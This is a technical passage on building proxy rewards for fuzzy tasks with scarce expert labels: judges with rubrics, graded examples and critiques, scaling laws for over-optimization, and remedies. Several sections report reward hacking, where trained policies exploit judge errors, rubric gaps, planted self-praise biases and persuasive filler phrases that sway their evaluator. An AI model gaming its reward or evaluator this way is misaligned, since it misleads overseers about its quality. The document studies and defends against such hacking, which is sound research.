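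A developer can bring the judge's grades closer to the expert's by putting some of the expert's labels in the judge's prompt. The prompt contains several outputs with the expert's scores and critiques, followed by a new output to grade in the same way. A few dozen labels are enough to fill a prompt. The judge's weights stay the same, so a developer who spots a mistake can add an example that corrects it and use the new prompt immediately.

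The judge has to process the examples in its prompt every time it grades. With 20 stories of 1,000 words each, it processes 21,000 words to grade one new story of the same length, although storing the results for the examples, which never change, avoids much of this computation. With only a few examples, the judge may also rely on something they share by accident. Ye and Benton got less improvement from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, though they used fewer labels in the prompt.

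### Turning criteria into a number

With a rubric, the judge answers several narrow questions instead of a single broad one. For *k* criteria with weights *w*₁ to *w*_k, let *c*_j be 1 if the output satisfies criterion *j* and 0 if it does not. The reward is the satisfied share of the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a plan to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues gave the weights below to their four categories of criteria. A "pitfall" is a common error, and the output receives the weight if it avoids that error.

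| Criterion | Category | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same questions with and without mistakes | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hides from the graders which version each answer came from | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Tests more than one chatbot | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids misspellings that turn one drug's name into another's | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |

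Plan A earns 2.6 of the 2.9 available, a reward of 0.90, and plan B earns 1.3, a reward of 0.45. If these were the only two rollouts, their advantages would be about +0.22 and −0.22. A third plan that met the same criteria as plan A but had a much cleverer design would also get 0.90.

A unit test fits the same formula, as a rubric with one criterion that a program checks. When a rubric has more criteria, checking each one separately takes many judgements: 12 criteria on 16 rollouts take 192 per prompt. *RLAC* (2026) argues that this makes rubric training hard to scale, and uses a critic model to choose what to check. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating also takes fewer judgements.

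The weights also influence training less than they seem to. If all 16 rollouts satisfy a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the average cancels it, however important the expert thought it was. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the human weights for evaluation, but during training give more influence to criteria the policy can still learn from.

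### Who writes the rubric

A rubric is usually specific to one prompt, and a training set contains thousands of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, far too many for experts to write criteria for. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer in the dataset. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

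When a judge model rated each response overall using the rubric, training on those ratings raised scores by up to 31%, relative to a plain prompt, on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is stronger evidence because its questions have known answers, whereas the same judge model supplied both the HealthBench scores and the training rewards. The overall rating generally did better than the weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision, did worse than criteria written for each question.

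In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Judge with a plain prompt | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
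| Rubrics by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were about as good as the physicians', but only when the model wrote them from a good answer. Rubrics written without one did no better than showing the judge the reference answer, since a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is well within the noise. An expert with an hour to spare may therefore help more by writing or approving one good answer than by listing criteria.

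Rubrics also helped judges of every size choose between two answers, and helped small judges most. In this test, a practitioner had approved one answer, and the other was a deliberately damaged version of it. Such pairs are probably easier to tell apart than two genuine attempts of similar quality.

### Telling the best outputs apart

As the policy improves, more of its rollouts meet every criterion and the rubric stops separating them. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors at this end of the scale do the most damage. Their argument starts from a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the proxy *r* is

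$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When β is 0.1, training raises the probability of a response with a reward of 0.9, relative to one with a reward of 0.5, by a factor of 55. Most of the trained policy's responses therefore score near the top of the proxy's scale.

To see what this does, let the true quality of a response be its rank among the original model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original model averages 0.5. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the average after training, which with β at 0.1 gives:

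- 0.90 if the proxy ranks every response correctly
- 0.90 if it ranks the worst half in reverse order
- 0.60 if it ranks the best half in reverse order

In all three cases, the policy has moved equally far from the original model. Mistakes about poor responses have almost no effect because training is already making those responses rare. For the same reason, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly can guide training nearly as well as a perfect one, once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

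The theory assumes that a response's proxy score depends only on its true quality. A real proxy may score the longer of two equally good stories higher, and the theory does not cover such errors.

If the argument holds, the proxy most needs to learn to tell excellent plans from very good ones, which is a problem when labels are scarce. These comparisons are close, and the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance unless they were confident and the scores were far apart. The labels experts agree on most would therefore be the least useful for training the proxy, because they compare plans that clearly differ in quality.

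Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing among the best responses. For each prompt, they collected responses from models stronger than the policy. GPT-4.1 scored these with the current rubric, compared the two highest-scoring ones, and added or revised a criterion to capture a difference between them. It then repeated the process with the revised rubric. In a medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied, although only one mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion requiring such imaging, which broke the tie.

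They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process. The table gives the trained model's win rate on medical questions against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. It also shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong responses and pairs of weak ones.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs |
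|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, so figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. They show how often the rubrics failed to separate two strong responses, even after refinement. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses for the win rates, so the win rates mainly show that the new rubrics captured its preferences better. The rise in the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351 is better evidence of real improvement, because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

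### Rewriting rubrics until they favour expert work

Ordinary rubrics did even worse than a plain prompt on the missing sections of academic papers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write an instruction for creating a rubric for each section, and the model's version outscored the author's every time under the resulting rubrics. The early rubrics tended to list every claim, method and result the section might mention. Model sections therefore scored well by summarizing the whole paper, while authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

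The researchers corrected this by changing the instruction that produces the rubrics:

1. A model reads the instruction and a paper with one section missing, and writes a rubric for that section.
2. A judge scores the author's section and a model's section with the rubric.
3. An optimizer, which is another language model, reads the instruction, the average gap between the two scores and the cases that went wrong. It rewrites the instruction to widen the gap in the author's favour.
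4. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers keep the best instruction.

They told the optimizer to look for differences in quality, not superficial signs of who wrote the text. They also limited the instruction's length so that the optimizer had to combine criteria instead of adding more. In a trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the model's sections initially led the authors' by 4.2 points on the held-out papers. After seven rounds on the training papers, the authors' sections led by up to 2.8 points on the held-out papers. The later rubrics rewarded sections that stayed within their purpose, contained carefully chosen material and gave precise details only where needed.

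This procedure needs no new labels because the researchers assume that an accomplished author's section is better than a model's. It also doesn't require asking experts for their criteria, which is an advantage because stated criteria often lowered accuracy for Lin and colleagues. The same procedure could presumably run on a few dozen pairs that an expert had ranked.

The rubrics might reward writing for being human rather than for being good. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5.6 with writers of different ability. The learned rubrics scored the best writers 1.39 points above the model, middling writers 0.95 above and weak writers 0.37 above. The lead should shrink in this way if the rubrics measure quality. But the rubrics missed some obvious features of style. After training on the story rubrics, a model wrote sentences averaging 27 words, compared with 17 for the human writers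 and 13 for the same model before training. Adding a second reward, computed by a program that compared statistics such as sentence length with those of the human text, brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. Training on the first set of rubrics alone raised the policy's score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0, where 10 is the human level, but lowered its score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. The researchers therefore trained on both sets and kept a third for evaluation. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the policy's lowest score across the three sets rose from 8.1 to 9.6, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. The two models tied at 9.6 on the third set, so the policy's lead came from the rubrics it had trained on.

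Single rounds on other kinds of writing gave mixed results. The score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest of any model tested. For Wikipedia sections it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a training judge that was too weak. When they used the untrained Qwen3.5-27B as a judge, it preferred model writing on both tasks, even with the learned rubrics.

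Jason Weston, one of the senior authors, announced in September that the team had solved the problem of "AI slop", or fluent but poor model writing, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained models, all judged by the authors. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. These results are unlikely to be due to chance. But because the trained model was compared only with the untrained one, they don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the rubrics, or whether the trained model now writes as well as an expert.

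### Training a judge on critiques

A developer with several hundred written critiques can train the judge on them. Each training example contains a prompt, an output, the expert's critique, and her score, in that order. Ordinary next-token training teaches the judge to write the critique the expert would have written. When the judge grades a rollout, it writes a critique and then a score based on it, and the program keeps only the score.

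Critiques can convey standards that the expert applies consistently but would not think to put in a rubric. Once trained, the judge no longer needs examples in its prompt, and it can be a smaller model.

A judge fine-tuned on a small set of labels may learn the expert's phrases without learning when they apply, and write a convincing critique followed by the wrong score. It also learns from outputs that the policy produced at one stage of training, so it may miss faults that appear later. Surge AI, a company that sells expert data, reports that Meta trained a verifier to check whether models had followed instructions, using thousands of evaluations by Surge's experts. Experts who judge short stories or research plans would need months to supply that many.

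### Comparing the costs

| Proxy | Expert input | Cost of scoring one output | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Thousands of preferences or more | One reading, no writing | The reason one output won |
| Judge with a plain prompt | None | One reading and a short answer | Any way the expert's taste differs from its own |
| Judge with graded examples | A few to a few dozen labels | Reading every example as well as the output | Faults that no example illustrates |
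| Judge with a rubric | Criteria, a good answer for each prompt, or a few dozen expert texts | One check per criterion, or one reading with the whole rubric | Qualities nobody put into words, and differences among outputs that meet the same criteria |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques | Hundreds or thousands of critiques | One reading and a written critique | New faults in outputs unlike the labelled ones |

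Even the slower proxies are much cheaper than people. RAND, a policy research institute, found that its best rubric-based grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. A run of 100,000 outputs with 12 criteria each requires a judge to make 1.2 million checks, which is a large but feasible computing job.

A proxy costs so little to run that it can score 100,000 outputs during training, and any output it wrongly scores highly can teach the policy to exploit the error. Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, warned in September 2026 that when a model is trained against a rubric, the judge's scores can keep rising while the quality of the outputs falls.

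## How training exploits the proxy reward

A proxy reward can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for training, because training makes some of its errors rarer and others more common. If a judge model scores a good story too low, the policy writes fewer stories like it, so that error does little further damage. If the judge scores a poor story too high, the policy writes more stories with the same fault, and the judge overrates those too. Over a long training run, errors in the policy's favour can come to make up a large part of its score.

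### Why quality eventually falls

Random errors alone would only slow progress. Suppose that an output's proxy score is its true merit *X* plus an independent error *Z* that averages zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the merit to expect from an output with proxy score *s*:

$$E[X \mid s] = E[X] + \left(s - E[X]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

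If the stories' merits have a standard deviation of 10 points and the proxy's errors have one of 5, merit accounts for 100/125, or 0.8, of the variance in scores. A story that scores 20 points above average is then about 16 points better than average, and one that scores 30 above is about 24 better. The proxy overstates these differences, but stories with higher scores are still better on average.

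Quality falls only if the proxy fails on outputs unlike those it learned from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the longer answers in the training data are always better, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and past some point the extra text raises the reward without improving the answer. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments, and they think failures of this kind cause most of the decline in quality.

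### How far training can go

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements to measure the decline than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human experts. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, then optimized against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large model.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the trained policy π and the original policy π₀ give to the trained policy's outputs:

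$$\mathrm{KL} = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A KL divergence of 5 means that the trained policy makes its typical output about 150 times as probable as the original policy did.

They tried two ways of optimizing. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy's weights stay fixed, and a program draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The other method was reinforcement learning. The expert reward, measured from a starting value of 0, followed a different curve for each:

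$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. Their values depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

- For best-of-*n*, α − 2β*d* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β).
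- For reinforcement learning, α − β log *d* − β = 0, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a reward of β times that distance.

The coefficients in this example are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward for best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward changes as follows.

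| KL divergence | *d* | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 (the peak) | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At the bottom of the table, the policy is no better than before training, though its proxy score has probably risen throughout.

Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a policy that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the greatest possible gain, while one that goes to twice that distance keeps 61%, whatever the coefficients. In these experiments, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a developer who is unsure when to stop should stop early.

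Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so policies could train against them for longer. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which is discouraging when labels are scarce. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

### What later work has changed

Later experiments have confirmed the rise and fall, but the exact curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the expert's. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. The two can put the peak in different places, so neither is a reliable way to predict when to stop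 training.

Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the expert reward of the original policy's outputs has standard deviation σ, then a policy that has moved a KL divergence of *K*, guided by *M* comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

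where *p* is the chance that a labelled output is relevant to a new prompt. If every labelled output were relevant, 1,000 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and 10,000 would allow 4.5. Ten times the expert's work raises the limit by 14%. Once *K* reaches roughly the logarithm of *M*, moving further from the original policy gains nothing and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

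Their experiments support this. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the expert, and the proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best expert reward, while √*M* explained 80.3%. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the square root is doubtful, but the diminishing returns are clear. The smooth fit also makes it unlikely that there was a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because the newer proxies started from more capable language models.

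Aouad and colleagues chose among a fixed model's outputs or reweighted them, and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that the pairs to be labelled are fixed in advance, but labels on new outputs generated during training could be more useful.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

When the proxy is a judge with a rubric, it can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the output doesn't satisfy, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge fixes only the first problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in experiments at Scale AI, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

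Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three of the more capable models rejected.

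| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training was therefore wrong about most of what the policy later learned to do. The judge's accuracy on the untrained policy's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy after training, because training favours answers that the judge gets wrong.

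The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts, such as giving a drug's dose but not its side effects. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or did not fully support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

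Gaps in the rubric hurt training even with the strong judge. On the medical questions, the panel of three models compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the original. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

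The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true, or that something was absent, held 8.6%. Nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded, so it is easier to write criteria for what it should mention. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to test whether the weighting was the cause.

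No human expert compared the answers, so the panel's verdict without a rubric could be wrong. It is still surprising, because judge models more often favour long answers than penalise them. It also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, where the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end of its run even though the panel, without a rubric, preferred the original policy's answers. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own criteria goes to things an answer should include. A higher score, including the gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported, can therefore come with faults that the criteria do not cover.

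### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed with a bias of their own choosing. One judge scores each output with the rubric. Another looks for a single irrelevant feature, and the policy gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is there:

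$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards biased toward one of four features: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. They tested each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the policy probably produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

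The policy picked up a bias sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers. In the first 60 steps on health questions, blessings were about equally common in good and poor answers, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the rubric score initially discouraged it, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. The self-praise bias then did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

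The testbed also lets researchers check whether a detector finds the right moment. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the saved outputs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the bonus. It works in four stages:

1. It compares outputs from early and late in training.
2. It proposes a shortcut that could explain the change.
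3. It counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps.
4. It narrows down the step at which the shortcut took hold.

The best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average, compared with 46 for Claude Code running Claude Opus, a general coding agent. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately found nothing in three of the six runs, probably because a self-praising answer looks ordinary until you see how many there are.

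Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted bias, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report a bias that isn't there, or how well it would separate the many overlapping biases of a real judge.

### Limiting the damage without a new proxy

Developers can correct the proxy reward with new expert labels, or limit the damage from its flaws without changing it. The available remedies help more with judge errors than with gaps in the rubric.

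| Remedy | If the judge misapplies a criterion | If the rubric omits something important |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Limits the damage, if a better judge checks the outputs | Limits the damage, if someone judges the outputs without the rubric |
| KL penalty | Limits how far the policy can exploit the error | Limits how far the policy can exploit the gap |
| Several judges | Reduces errors that the judges do not share | Does nothing if they all use the same rubric |
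| Rubric dropout | Makes shortcuts pay less reliably | Cannot supply the missing criterion |
| Some true labels | Corrects the judge | Helps only if the label covers the whole output |

Early stopping needs a signal other than the training score. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. Scoring every checkpoint with the panel is expensive, so they used the policy's own probabilities instead. They collected the policy's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. It tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. But the panel's score and this difference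 both depend on the rubric, so neither would reveal a gap in it.

Gao and colleagues found that a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from the original, worked much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher expert reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

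### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If a bulleted list satisfies "well organised" on every prompt, the policy soon puts one in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, also at Scale AI) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all rollouts for a prompt with the same shortened rubric so that the scores are comparable.

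Dropout doesn't change which rollouts come out ahead on average, but it adds noise, mostly where a rollout's lead depends on a single criterion. If each criterion drops out with probability *f*, and criterion *k* contributes *c*_k to a rollout's lead over its group, then the lead that remains has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

If one rollout leads by a full point on one criterion and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten, both keep an average lead of 0.5 when *f* is 0.5. The standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first rollout but only 0.16 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal from the rollout that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition.

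To measure exploitation, two judges scored the policy's answers every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same benchmark rubrics. The *proxy–gold gap* is the difference between their scores. A gap that widens while the stronger judge's score falls is a warning sign of exploitation, whereas a constant gap could just mean that one judge is more lenient. In medical training without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44.

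The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Apart from the peak, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Peak score, stronger judge | Later score, stronger judge | Later proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, about 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

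Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better policy than training to step 600 with it. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't afford to use the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, to find the peak.

The medical gains are also small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout twice on medical questions, and the later scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The score without dropout was 23.2%, so only one of the two runs showed a gain, of three points. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than the difference between these two runs, but they come from single runs.

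Rubrics often state one requirement several times, and random dropout usually leaves at least one copy. If three criteria repeat a requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than random dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from a repeat of the medical comparison. In the earlier pair of medical runs, random dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

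Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a version of Tyagi and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. Training this way scored 27.0% on the medical benchmark, lower than training with no remedy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the approach gives the most weight to the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Several judges and a few true answers

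A developer can do without a rubric by asking a model general questions about each output. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and take the reward from the probability that an evaluator gives to the desired reply. With several evaluators *j* and questions *k*, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

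where *p* is that probability and the weights *v* and *w* are set by hand. With one evaluator and one question, a 90% probability of "Yes" gives a reward of −0.11 and a 10% probability gives −2.30.

One experiment used school mathematics problems whose answers could be checked but were kept out of the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. But when training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to agree.

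Stopping training when accuracy levelled off avoided the collapse, but it did not fix the weakness and required problems with known answers. Averaging the rewards from four different evaluator models made progress smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found wording that most of the evaluators accepted, so they evidently shared the weakness.

Showing the evaluator the correct answer worked better. With correct answers on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended run, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. It is not obvious why so few were enough, since empty phrases could still earn reward on the other 99% of prompts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. If so, the effect may depend on the evaluator sharing its weights with the policy, so that training on those prompts changes both. A separate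 judge with fixed weights might need correct answers on more prompts.

For a fuzzy task, labelling 1% of the outputs in a 100,000-output run would require 1,000 expert labels, about a month's work for one expert. In mathematics, the evaluator can use the same known answer to check every rollout for a prompt, and that answer is always right. A short story has no single correct version to show the evaluator, so the expert would have to judge each rollout separately and would sometimes be wrong.

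## Measuring the proxy and the policy with few expert labels

A developer needs to know before training whether optimizing a proxy will raise the expert reward, and during training how much the expert reward has changed. She can't learn either from the proxy's own scores, since they keep rising during over-optimization. Both measurements require expert labels, which come from the same scarce supply she needs for building the proxy.

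### What one training step does to the expert reward

Ye and Benton derive a simple estimate. Let *J* be the average expert reward of the policy's outputs. For each prompt, that is the sum over all possible outputs of the output's probability times its expert reward. A training step changes the probabilities but not the expert's opinion of any output, so

$$\Delta J = E_x\left[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\right]$$

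The earlier approximation for a training step, Δπ ≈ η π *A*, with step size η and the proxy's advantages *A*_pr, turns this into

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,E\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

To first order, then, the expert reward changes by η times the average product of expert reward and proxy advantage. Replacing the expert reward in this product with the expert advantage *A*_exp makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, because proxy advantages average zero within a prompt.

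Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt, and both the proxy and the expert score them.

| Story | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | Expert score | Expert advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −15 | 55 | −5 | 75 |
| 2 | 70 | −5 | 50 | −10 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | +5 | 65 | +5 | 25 |
| 4 | 90 | +15 | 70 | +10 | 150 |

The products average 75. If the four stories are equally likely and η is 0.001, one step raises the average expert reward from 60 to 60.075, even though the proxy overrates every story and puts the first two in the wrong order.

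### Advantage correlation

The average product depends on how widely the proxy spreads its scores. A proxy that doubled every score would double the product without ranking the stories any better. Dividing by the standard deviations of both sets of advantages removes this effect and gives the *advantage correlation*:

$$\rho = E_x\left[\frac{E_y\left[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x\right]}{\sigma\left[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x\right]\,\sigma\left[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x\right]}\right]$$

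In the example, the standard deviations are 11.2 for the proxy and 7.9 for the expert, so the correlation is 75/(11.2 × 7.9), or about 0.85. Standard GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, so on a single prompt, the immediate gain from training on the proxy would be the correlation times that from training on the expert's own scores.

Correlating the pooled scores without subtracting each prompt's average can give a very different result. Suppose the proxy scores two shipwreck stories 80 and 84 and two stories about a tax audit 50 and 54, while the expert gives the same four stories 74, 70, 44 and 40. The pooled correlation is 0.97 because both graders score the shipwreck stories higher. But within each prompt, the proxy ranks the stories in the opposite order from the expert, so the advantage correlation is −1 and training on the proxy would make both kinds of story worse.

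A low correlation may also be partly due to noise in the expert's scores. If an expert's scores for stories on one prompt have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the noise in those scores has a standard deviation of 4.5, as in Ye and Benton's story setting, even a proxy that matched every story's true merit would reach a correlation of only about 0.66. The noise doesn't bias the average product, though, so the predicted gain is still right on average.

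### How many labels the correlation takes

Ye and Benton found that a clean estimate of the correlation takes roughly 1,000 expert scores. They used 16 rollouts for each of 50 story prompts, or 800 scores, and 16 for each of 60 research proposals, or 960. At 10 minutes per output, a human expert would need about 133 hours to score the stories and 160 to score the plans.

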